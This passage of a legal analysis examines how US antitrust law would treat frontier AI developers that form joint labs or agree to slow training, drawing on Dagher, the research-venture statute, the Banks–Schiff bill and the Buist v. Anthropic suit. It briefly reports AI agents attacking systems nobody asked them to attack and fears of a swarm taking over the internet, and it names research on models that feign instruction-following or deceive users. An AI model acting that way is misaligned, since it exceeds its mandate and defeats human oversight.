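One exclusion covers limits on the parents' other research, which matters a great deal if a lab's owners want to slow down everywhere. An agreement to "restrict or require participation" by a parent in other research loses protection unless the limit is "reasonably required to prevent misappropriation" of the parents' confidential information or the venture's results. A rule might pass if it barred engineers who have learned the joint lab's methods from working on a parent's own models for a year. A promise that no parent will train a large model anywhere else goes far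 beyond what is needed to protect secrets. The owners may sincerely want that promise in order to prevent a catastrophe, but the statute accepts only the prevention of misappropriation as a reason for such a limit.

### Is a training run research or production?

That exception gives the parents' promise not to train elsewhere a narrow chance of protection, but only if training counts as research. If training counts as production, the promise falls under a different exclusion, for agreements that restrict any production "other than the production by such venture". That exclusion has no exception for guarding secrets, so the promise would not be protected.

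The statute's wording doesn't settle whether a training run is research or production. The research purposes include the "experimental production and testing of models", though Congress presumably had physical models in mind, not neural networks. A short run that tests a new design is research in any ordinary sense. A long run that yields the model a company sells looks more like production. But developers often learn what such a model can do only by training and testing it, so the run is also an experiment.

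Whether the joint lab's own training runs count as research or production matters less, because the statute lets a venture combine the two, but it does affect damages. A production venture gets the single-damages rule only if its main facilities are in the United States and every company that controls a parent is American or comes from a country that treats American firms equally in such ventures. If the venture uses existing facilities, it must also make a new product or technology to qualify. Training a new model in a parent's existing data center would probably meet that condition, but taking over the parents' current models would not.

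In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), Felstead writes that the statute expressly excludes agreements that restrict output. This is true of the parents' separate output but seems too broad for the venture's own, since the production exclusion does not cover "the production by such venture". That exclusion would not apply if the joint lab's board decided to train one model a year instead of three. *Dagher* left open whether a venture may choose its quantity as well as its price, and the statute gives some support to the argument that it may.

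The support has limits, because the rule of reason protects only people who are "making or performing a contract to carry out a joint venture", and the venture must have one of the listed purposes. A lab that trained slowly and tested each model for months could easily name one, but a lab that its owners had set up so that nobody would train anything would struggle to. If the lab gave finished models to its parents to sell, an agreement on when each parent could release them would fall under another exclusion, which covers limits on the parents' marketing.

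Felstead suggests that Congress amend the statute to allow output restrictions that demonstrably reduce risk, provided they are temporary and open to review. He would tie them to specific triggers, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability.

### What the agencies used to say about slower research

Until December 2024 the owners of a research venture could also consult the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which the Department of Justice and the FTC issued in 2000. Under the guidelines, the agencies regarded most joint research as good for competition, but they also considered whether an agreement would make the partners more able or more willing to cut back their research, for example by slowing its pace. They worried most about partners with market power over an existing product, since new research might reduce their profits from that product. Developers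 with popular models on the market fit that description rather well.

The FTC applied this sort of reasoning after the drug company Genzyme bought Novazyme in 2001. Both were working on a treatment for Pompe disease, a rare and often fatal disorder, and the deal left Genzyme without a competitor in that research. The FTC closed its investigation in 2004. Chairman Timothy Muris saw no evidence that the deal had slowed the work and did not think that fewer research programs necessarily meant less innovation. Commissioner Mozelle Thompson dissented because he would have presumed harm from a merger that left only one program. A lab that openly planned to go slowly could not rely on Muris's argument, which depended on the buyer still trying to finish the drug.

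The guidelines also contained two "safety zones" in which the agencies would not ordinarily challenge a venture. One covered ventures whose members had no more than 20 percent of each affected market. The other covered research ventures when at least three other independent research efforts had the specialized assets and the incentive to do similar work. *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission*, from the technology policy institute ITIF, quotes both provisions.

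If four of the eight imaginary developers pooled their research, their venture would pass the second test as long as the other four had enough chips and skilled staff to be close substitutes. It would pass even though its members had 75 percent of current sales. If only six developers existed, two would remain outside the venture and it would fail. Chinese labs might make up the shortfall. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Just Security, 2026) reports testimony by the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety, that foreign models trail American ones by four to six months. It is debatable whether a lab that far behind is a close substitute. If such a lab depends partly on copying the leaders' models, a slower leader might slow it down too.

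The safety zones did not cover agreements that were illegal per se or ventures that the agencies analyzed as mergers, and the government analyzed Equilon as a merger in its *Dagher* brief. Owners who combined their labs more completely to qualify for *Dagher* were therefore less likely to qualify for the safety zones.

### Withdrawal and the 2026 inquiry

The agencies withdrew the guidelines on December 11, 2024. ITIF lists their reasons: the guidelines had fallen behind the case law and modern economics, created safe harbors that no statute provided, and did not address newer technologies such as AI. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner at the FTC and now its chairman, dissented. The American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges* notes that the agencies advised companies to read the statutes and cases for themselves.

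On February 23, 2026, the agencies, under new leadership, opened an inquiry, which the Department of Justice announced in *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Seek Public Comment for Guidance*. Many commenters wanted the safety zones back. ITIF asked for the 20 percent zone and a presumption in favor of research ventures that left more than two competitors in the field, an easier test to meet than the old one. TechFreedom (2026), a technology think tank, called the old research zone narrow and static. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, wanted more predictability but no liability beyond existing law.

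Some commenters discussed AI directly. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, wrote specifically to ask for guidance on AI safety and security. The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, made an economic case for joint AI research. It argued that a company does too little research on its own because it can't capture all the benefits of a basic discovery, and that few companies have all the chips, staff and data they need. The first point matches the high-spillover case in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, in which partners do more research than rivals. The argument supports generous treatment of joint labs that speed research up, but not of a lab formed to slow it down.

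The agencies do not appear to have issued replacement guidelines by early December 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) said in July that they were still working on an update, and Just Security reported in August that they had published nothing on AI security collaboration. One antitrust specialist the Chamber consulted in November thought guidance might well be needed but doubted that today's agencies would handle the matter well.

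### Asking the Justice Department in advance

Two of those specialists suggested business review letters. A company that is unsure about a plan can describe it to the Justice Department's Antitrust Division and ask whether the Division would sue. The Division may decline to answer. If it does answer, it states only its present intention, and it remains free to sue if the plan turns out to harm competition. Executives who could otherwise face prison can take reassurance from the Division's statement that it has never brought criminal charges over a plan it cleared after full and honest disclosure.

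Like any federal decision not to sue, the letter leaves states and private plaintiffs free to sue. It also doesn't bind the FTC, which has its own procedure for advisory opinions. The Division publishes requests and its replies, so developers couldn't keep their inquiry about the lab private, even if they then dropped the idea.

Just Security objects that the process often takes months, too long for researchers who have just discovered a dangerous flaw in each other's models. It also objects that the research-venture statute's notification procedure suits formal contracts better than urgent telephone calls. Both objections have less force against a jointly owned lab, because its owners would take months to negotiate a written contract anyway and could ask for a letter in the meantime. The agencies can also choose to move faster. In March 2020 they promised to answer requests about the pandemic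 within seven days, though the companies that took up the offer mostly wanted to get more supplies to hospitals, which is easier to approve than a plan to reduce output.

### The Banks–Schiff bill

Only Congress can give the developers protection that also holds against private plaintiffs. On July 23, 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), with a companion effort in the House. They presented it largely as a defense against distillation, in which a foreign lab trains a model on the outputs of an American one. Just Security quotes the Frontier Model Forum's head as saying that antitrust concerns had kept its members from even discussing how to counter distillation. The article is not neutral, because its authors' institute advised the bill's sponsors, but the quoted testimony is first-hand.

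The first of the bill's two exemptions lets companies share information and assist each other on listed AI security risks, including theft by China and three other countries, help with biological or cyber weapons, and the loss of human control over an AI system. It follows a 2015 statute that did the same for cybersecurity threats.

The second, much broader exemption would allow companies to agree on "delaying or otherwise limiting" the release, development or training of AI, if their exclusive purpose is to reduce the listed risks. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, describes this exemption more narrowly, as covering delays in the deployment of high-risk models. But the bill's text would also cover a joint pause in training by companies that remained competitors.

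Before starting, the companies would have to send the Justice Department a written notice naming the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They would not need its consent, and the bill sets no waiting period or maximum length for a pause. The notice would be confidential, so customers might not learn of the pause from the government.

If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose of reducing a listed risk. "Exclusive" here means that any other purpose played at most an insubstantial part. A developer that also expected to save several billion dollars on chips would face hard questions about its purpose under cross-examination. The Justice Department could obtain an injunction if the companies failed to prove their purpose, or if the department showed that the pause was likely to increase the listed risks overall,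 perhaps by letting a less careful foreign lab take the lead.

The bill expressly excludes price fixing, market division and boycotts from protection, but only under the exemption for sharing information. For an agreed delay, the exclusive-purpose test alone would have to exclude them. That might be enough, since price fixing is unlikely to have the exclusive purpose of preventing a cyberattack, but the difference is odd in a bill whose sponsors emphasize its safeguards.

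Policy Soup (2026), a site that tracks legislation, lists the bill as referred to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Senators had also tried to put a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defense bill, as Gold reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026). The administration has dismissed the companies' request for a broader exemption as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

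If the bill became law, developers that only wanted to slow down would have much less reason to form a joint lab, because they could agree to pause while remaining separate companies. If they formed one anyway, they could invoke the bill to defend their promise not to train elsewhere, which the research-venture statute would probably not protect. They would still have to defend the merger of their labs under Section 7, because the bill exempts agreements to delay or limit AI but does not mention acquisitions.

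## Could a jointly owned frontier lab decide to train slowly or not at all

Unless Congress passes the Banks–Schiff bill or a similar one, frontier developers that want to slow down together have to do so under existing law. In September 2026 the heads of four developers publicly endorsed slower development, and subscribers sued within a week. The companies had no joint lab, so their case is a baseline for judging how much a joint lab would help.

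### Nine hours on a Saturday

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026), Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei argued that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He worried that AI had begun to speed up AI research, and cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, and thought that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger.

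Amodei wanted "pacing" to begin with each company letting outside evaluators work inside it, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not the others did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Pacing did not mean halting training. He acknowledged that some of the coordination between companies would be "legally challenging".

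Berkowitz (2026) recounted the replies in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour later. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed early that afternoon that "we need to pace the frontier". In the evening, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed working through.

Amodei had also asked the government to mediate talks between the labs, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Altman answered that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption.

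The complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic*, filed on September 18, relies on these exchanges. It describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". As Stan explains, the alleged confirmation came from OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, who said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. They have no internal documents or confidential witnesses. They also don't claim that the executives' fears are fake, and under *Professional Engineers* they largely don't need to.

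The complaint is weakest in showing that the companies made an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that an antitrust plaintiff must state facts suggesting that the defendants actually agreed, and that similar behavior by rivals is not enough. "Dario is right" may be an opinion about public policy rather than a promise to act, and none of the three replies named a speed or a date. Lehane's statement is potentially more damaging because it concerns work the companies did together, but they could have worked on safety tests without agreeing on a pace.

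The companies may also lobby together. The Supreme Court has held since *Noerr*, a 1961 case about railroads and truckers, that competitors do not violate the Sherman Act by jointly asking the government for a law that would restrict competition. The plaintiffs say they don't object to requests for regulation or an exemption. They will presumably rely more on Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption.

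Plaintiffs would also have to prove what they lost. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and a jury decides that slower progress made the service worth 5 percent less. That subscriber has lost $12 in a year, and 20 million subscribers have lost $240 million, which trebling raises to $720 million. The 5 percent would be very hard to establish, since nobody knows which models the companies would otherwise have released.

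No ruling appears to have been reported by early December 2026, when the suit was eleven weeks old.

### Firmer agreements and official doubts

Developers would need more than social media posts to make a pause hold. Felstead examines a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, under which a developer stops work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The other developers are notified and stop work on similar models until the danger has been dealt with. Felstead thinks the legal risk depends on how firmly the developers commit themselves. A formal contract between them risks per se condemnation. Separate contracts with a common auditor, which would run the tests and trigger the pauses, would be somewhat safer. Even then, one company's failed test would stop another company's work, so a court might still find an agreement among the companies.

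Felstead does not discuss joint ventures, but his analysis explains their appeal. The managers of a single lab can decide when to train without the firm commitments that rival labs would need, and that a plaintiff could use against those rivals.

Officials have given developers little reason to expect a waiver. On September 15 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an antitrust exemption. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he thought the regulation would keep out new competitors while the exemption freed existing ones from competing with each other. He was giving his personal opinion and noted that the president sets AI policy. But President Trump has also rejected the calls for regulation, and the Associated Press reports that he considers efforts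 to limit AI part of a "conspiracy". The exemption that the administration dismissed as "moat-digging" was apparently broader than the waiver in Amodei's essay. Law360 describes it as protection for a coordinated slowdown, while Amodei had asked for permission to hold certain conversations.

On September 29 Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is unlikely to help a company that agrees with its rivals to slow down, because the best defense Felstead identifies is that the company was obeying a binding law, and a voluntary accord is not one.

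Critics outside the administration also distrust the companies. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse", though they also want a structure for safety talks until Washington has better leadership. Their suspicion is hard for outsiders to confirm or refute, because a developer that fears a catastrophe would ask for the same exemption as one that wants to spend less on chips, and many developers probably have both motives.

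In November Amodei moved toward measures that need no agreement between rivals. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems improve themselves, and describes steps that Anthropic is taking alone. Neither raises much difficulty under Section 1.

### A promise to join a rival

Amodei's plan would leave the companies separate. OpenAI came closer to proposing a joint effort in its 2018 charter, where it promised to stop competing with and start assisting any other "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. It isn't clear that OpenAI still considers itself bound by this promise.

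A promise OpenAI makes by itself is not an agreement with a competitor. But the charter left the details to later agreements, and their legality would depend on what OpenAI contributed. If OpenAI moved its chips and staff into the other project and shared the profits and losses, the deal would look like a merger. If it stopped training and collected a fee from the other developer, the deal would look more like the ones in which Noranda and Falconbridge paid acid producers to cut production. Those producers at least then distributed their rival's acid, which helped bring it to market.

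Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a different kind of joint lab in 2023, a multinational consortium that would do all advanced AI development while governments banned it everywhere else. This lab would depend on treaties and legislation, so private joint venture law would matter much less to it than to a lab that developers set up.

### Four designs compared

Suppose four leading developers want to own a lab together. They could build any of the following:

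- **A replacement lab.** The developers move all their frontier training into it and leave the field themselves.
- **A side lab.** They share a lab but keep training their own models, within limits they have agreed on.
- **A safety lab.** They share only safety research and compete in everything else.
- **An idle company.** They form a company whose sole purpose is not to train.

| Design | Is the venture real? | Is the slow pace a decision about its own product? | Limits on the parents | Likely review | Who might sue |
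|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement lab | Yes, if the parents pool assets and share losses | Yes | A promise not to return, which is defensible while the lab operates | Rule of reason for the pace; merger challenge likely | Federal agencies, states, customers, AI researchers |
| Side lab | Yes | Only for the lab's own models | Caps on their own training, probably naked | Per se rule a serious risk for the caps; merger review of the lab | The same, with some risk of prosecution |
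| Safety lab | Probably | It has no pace of frontier training to set | None | Rule of reason, usually favorable | Few, unless the parents share business plans |
| Idle company | Probably not | No, because it has no product | A complete ban on training | Per se rule | Federal agencies, states and customers, with the highest risk of prosecution |

### One lab in place of four

The replacement lab is the closest to Equilon. The parents would contribute their chips, staff and models, split the profits in a fixed ratio and stop training frontier models themselves. They would be safest if they contributed their chatbots and business customers too. If they kept those, the lab would be a common supplier to four companies that still competed for customers, like the jointly owned flour mill in the government's *Dagher* brief. By releasing models slowly, the lab could hold back all four companies' products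 even if the companies never discussed them.

Suppose the parents do contribute everything. A year later, the lab's board decides to train one large model over the next 18 months instead of three. The parents no longer compete in training, so the vote does not end any competition between them. *Dagher* supports the owners better here than in any other version of the slowdown, although it concerned a price rather than the pace of research. A court would most likely apply the rule of reason, and a plaintiff would have to show that customers were worse off. The lab's plans from before the vote would be useful evidence, especially if they included three models and forecasts of what customers would pay for them.

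The owners would be in a weaker position if they had written the same schedule into the founding agreement. The schedule might still escape the per se rule, because Justice Thomas did not seem to care when Texaco and Shell had settled on a single price. But a plaintiff could challenge it together with the lab's formation, and the agencies could read it before the lab existed. The parents would also have negotiated it while they were still rivals, and a judge who already doubted the venture could easily see the whole arrangement as mainly an agreement to slow down.

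A fixed schedule also makes the lab less like a single firm. Equilon's manager could change the price of gasoline whenever the market changed. If the lab's board needs the consent of all four parents to train a second model, any of them can stop it from responding to its customers. The founders could instead require the lab to finish certain safety tests before each larger run and leave the dates to the board. Many careful firms have such a rule. The rule would protect the owners less if their emails showed that they had chosen the tests because the tests would take 18 months.

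A temporary pause is easier to defend than closure. Felstead notes Anthropic's statement that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". If rivals put such terms in writing, the document would help to prove an agreement between them. Inside a replacement lab, the same terms would be ordinary company policy and would help the owners show that they intended to resume training. During the pause, the lab could keep selling its existing models and have its staff study them. Customers could complain that a new product was late, but they could not claim that the lab had withdrawn from the market.

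Permanently closing the lab is riskier. If the owners released one another from their promise not to compete, the closure might resemble the end of an ordinary venture that its owners no longer wanted. If they kept the promise, they would be like the bakers who close their shared bakery but still promise each other not to bake. An indefinite pause would become harder to distinguish from that second kind of closure as the engineers left and the chips became obsolete.

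The owners' strongest argument is that a single company with the same chips and staff could train as slowly as it liked. Section 1 would not apply to its schedule, and *Dagher* compares a fully integrated venture to such a company. A judge who rejected the comparison would have to decide how fast an AI lab ought to train, and judges have no obvious standard for that.

The opposing argument is that such a company would normally face competition from the other three, and a plaintiff challenging the lab's formation would point to the loss of that competition. The owners would need to show some benefit from combining, and avoiding duplicate work is probably the best candidate. If each of the four would have spent $2 billion on a similar model, and the lab builds one for $3 billion, the parents save $5 billion.

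Part of that saving may be a real gain in efficiency, since four training runs may repeat much of the same work. But customers who could have chosen among four models now have one, and savings that come from giving customers worse terms don't count as efficiencies under the agencies' merger guidelines. The slow schedule makes the problem worse, because some of the savings come from spending less on better models.

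The owners have the better argument about the per se rule, though a weaker one about whether forming the lab is legal. Formation matters more in practice because a lab that combined most of the industry would probably face a merger challenge before its board voted on a training schedule.

AI researchers could also sue, because four employers that now compete to hire them would become one. The college athletes in *Alston* won part of their case as suppliers of labor, not as customers. A researcher could argue that the combination had lowered salaries, even if the lab's slow pace did not harm the users of its models.

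### A shared lab beside the old ones

Developers might prefer the side lab because they could keep their own businesses. They would fund a joint lab to train some models and continue to train others themselves, but promise to cap the computing power used in each of their own runs.

Even if the lab is a genuine joint venture, that does not make this promise lawful. The cap applies to models each parent owns separately, so it is outside the venture's core activity on any reading of *Dagher*, much like the limits on the studios' films and PolyGram's old album.

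The parents could give a commercial reason for the cap. Without the cap, each might keep its best engineers and newest chips for its own models and neglect the joint lab while learning from its discoveries. Judge Sotomayor accepted a similar concern about free riding in the baseball case. But the parents could solve this problem more directly by each promising the joint lab a minimum contribution, such as 30,000 chips and 200 researchers, and using the rest as they liked. A court would want to know why they had limited their own training instead. If they answered that they wanted to slow AI down, they would again be defending a slowdown among competitors, and the joint lab would add little to their case.

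The joint lab's own pace would also be open to suspicion. Suppose it could build a model for $1 billion and earn $3 billion from it, but $2.5 billion of that would come from customers who would otherwise have paid the parents for their own models. An independent lab would make $2 billion and go ahead. The parents would lose $500 million between them, not counting what they save by serving fewer customers, so they have a financial reason to vote against the model. They might vote against it because it is dangerous, but a plaintiff would certainly point out that the vote also protected the parents' own sales.

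The directors would also learn much about one another's plans. To decide what the joint lab should train, they might want to know what each parent was already training, and competitors with that information may not need a formal cap to limit training together. The parents could appoint directors who had no role in their own labs, which would reduce this danger but also make the board less useful for slowing everybody down.

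The side lab therefore has more legal problems than a shared lab without caps. The plaintiffs in *Buist* have to argue that some public statements amount to an agreement to slow down, whereas anyone who sued over the side lab could show the court a written contract. The Justice Department could also bring criminal charges if it considered the lab a cover for an obvious cartel, though it would probably hesitate if the companies had acted openly and their lawyers could point to a working joint lab.

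### A lab for safety research

The safety lab has the fewest legal problems but does the least to slow anyone down, because its work doesn't require the parents to limit what they train or sell. It might study how attackers bypass a model's safeguards, or how to detect a model that only pretends to follow instructions. Lawfare lists both, along with model theft, among the risks that justify cooperation between developers.

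If the parents fund the lab together and share its results, it is probably a real joint venture. Whether it qualifies as one matters less here than for the other designs, because the research-venture statute also protects looser arrangements. A plaintiff would struggle to identify a harmed customer, unless the lab gave the parents a way to exchange prices or release dates.

In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller of the law firm Vinson & Elkins points to several existing avenues for collective safety work, which offer different degrees of protection and oversight. He thinks developers have more room for such work than the argument about a waiver suggests. But officials are monitoring the field. In April 2026, Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* reported that Assefi, then the Justice Department's antitrust chief, was asked about a reported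 partnership among OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to stop Chinese developers from copying their models. He declined to discuss it specifically but said the department monitored such matters in AI. A safety lab would be wise to keep records of what its members share.

The safety lab could affect the pace of training indirectly. Suppose it discovers that a common training method makes models more likely to deceive their users, and publishes the result. Each parent then decides independently whether to stop using the method. If all four stop, they have behaved alike without necessarily agreeing to anything, and a plaintiff would need more evidence under *Twombly*. Customers and insurers could also read the result, and might put pressure on a developer that kept using the method.

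The parents might want a firmer arrangement in which they all promise to stop whenever the lab finds a danger. The lab would then act as the common auditor in Alaga and Schuett's scheme, with the added difficulty that the parents own it. The same promise might be lawful if each parent instead made it to its own customers, for example in a contract guaranteeing that no model will go on sale before passing the lab's tests. Customers could ask for that guarantee or buy from a developer that doesn't offer it.

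The safety lab might not slow AI at all. Some developers delay their models because they can't make them reliable enough to sell. If joint research solves that problem, they will release the next model sooner. Amodei would presumably still welcome safer models, but he would not get the extra time he asked for.

### A company that trains nothing

The idle company comes closest to a plain agreement not to compete. Suppose each developer gives it 100,000 chips, its charter bars it from ever switching them on, and the developers promise not to buy replacements.

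The idle company's owners have pooled valuable assets and will lose money as the chips age, so they might claim to meet the *Maricopa* test. But Justice Stevens described partners who share "the opportunities for profit" as well as the risk of loss. The idle company has nothing to sell and so no prospect of a profit. Any financial gain to its owners would come from outside the company, through saving on training or selling their existing models for longer without improving them. The refiners in *Socony-Vacuum* also spent money, buying surplus gasoline to keep it off the market, and the Supreme Court still condemned their scheme per se.

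Giving the company some other task would help only if the slowdown depended on that task. For example, the company could inspect data centers to check that nobody was training. Inspection is a real service, but its main purpose here would be to enforce the owners' promise to one another. Providing it would not justify the slowdown, just as a cartel can't justify itself by hiring an accountant to check its members' sales.

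The best legal argument for the idle company is its novelty. Courts are supposed to have considerable experience with a type of restraint before they condemn it automatically, and no court has judged a company that competitors formed to prevent a catastrophe. Judge Posner's reluctance in *Sulfuric Acid* to apply the per se rule to an unfamiliar arrangement gives this argument a little support. The idle company's owners might also give up enormous profits, which would make an ordinary commercial motive less believable.

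I doubt it would succeed. Posner had evidence that the acid agreements brought customers a cheaper product, and the owners of the idle company would have nothing similar to show. Courts have plenty of experience with competitors who agree not to produce. The reason for this agreement is new, but *Professional Engineers* makes a court unlikely to accept safety as a justification for restricting competition. The criminal risk is also greatest here because the owners could hardly claim to have misunderstood what the company was for.

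Even developers who favor slower progress may not want such a company. Amodei wrote in November that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

### Competitors outside the lab

Any of these ventures would have outside competitors, at home or in China. Those competitors would strengthen the owners' legal position but make the slowdown less effective.

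Suppose a replacement lab is five months ahead of its nearest outside competitor and decides to work at half speed while the competitor continues at full speed. The lab then loses one month of its lead every two months, so the competitor catches up after ten months. The owners could cite this in court as evidence that they cannot deprive customers of better models for long, at least if the competitor has enough chips to serve those customers.

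Now suppose that models become dangerous after another 12 months of progress at the original speed. The lab's owners want to double that to 24 months. But the competitor, five months behind, gets there in 17, so the world gains five months instead of 12. In general, if the danger is *D* months away at full speed, the lab works at a fraction *s* of that speed and the nearest competitor is *L* months behind, the delay is

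min(*D*/*s* − *D*, *L*).

However much the lab slows down, it can delay the danger by no more than its lead over other developers. Amodei made the same point about China, writing that pacing in democracies "will be limited by the lead that U.S. companies have over authoritarian regimes" (quoted in Berkowitz). David Sacks, a former Trump official, was among those who argued that a slowdown would let those regimes catch up. He also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Either company could slow down alone without violating Section 1, but if they agreed to do so together, they would risk a suit like *Buist*.

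If the nearest competitor were 18 months behind instead, it would not catch up for three years, and the lab could get its full 12-month delay. The slowdown would be much more effective, but customers would have no equally good model to switch to in the meantime, and a plaintiff would find it far easier to prove market power.

The calculation assumes that the competitor's speed does not depend on the lab's. If the competitor learns mainly by copying the lab's models, it will slow down when the lab does, and the delay could be longer than five months. That would help the lab's safety case but weaken the owners' claim that the competitor protects their customers, because a competitor that can improve only after the lab has improved is a poor alternative for customers who want a better model now.

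The owners could invite the competitor to join. That would close the gap in the slowdown if nobody else was close behind, but it would also remove the customers' best alternative. Each new member would raise a replacement lab's market share and make a merger challenge more likely. In a side lab, each new member would bring one more developer under the caps. Only the safety lab could admit every serious developer without much legal risk, because its members could still train as fast as they liked.
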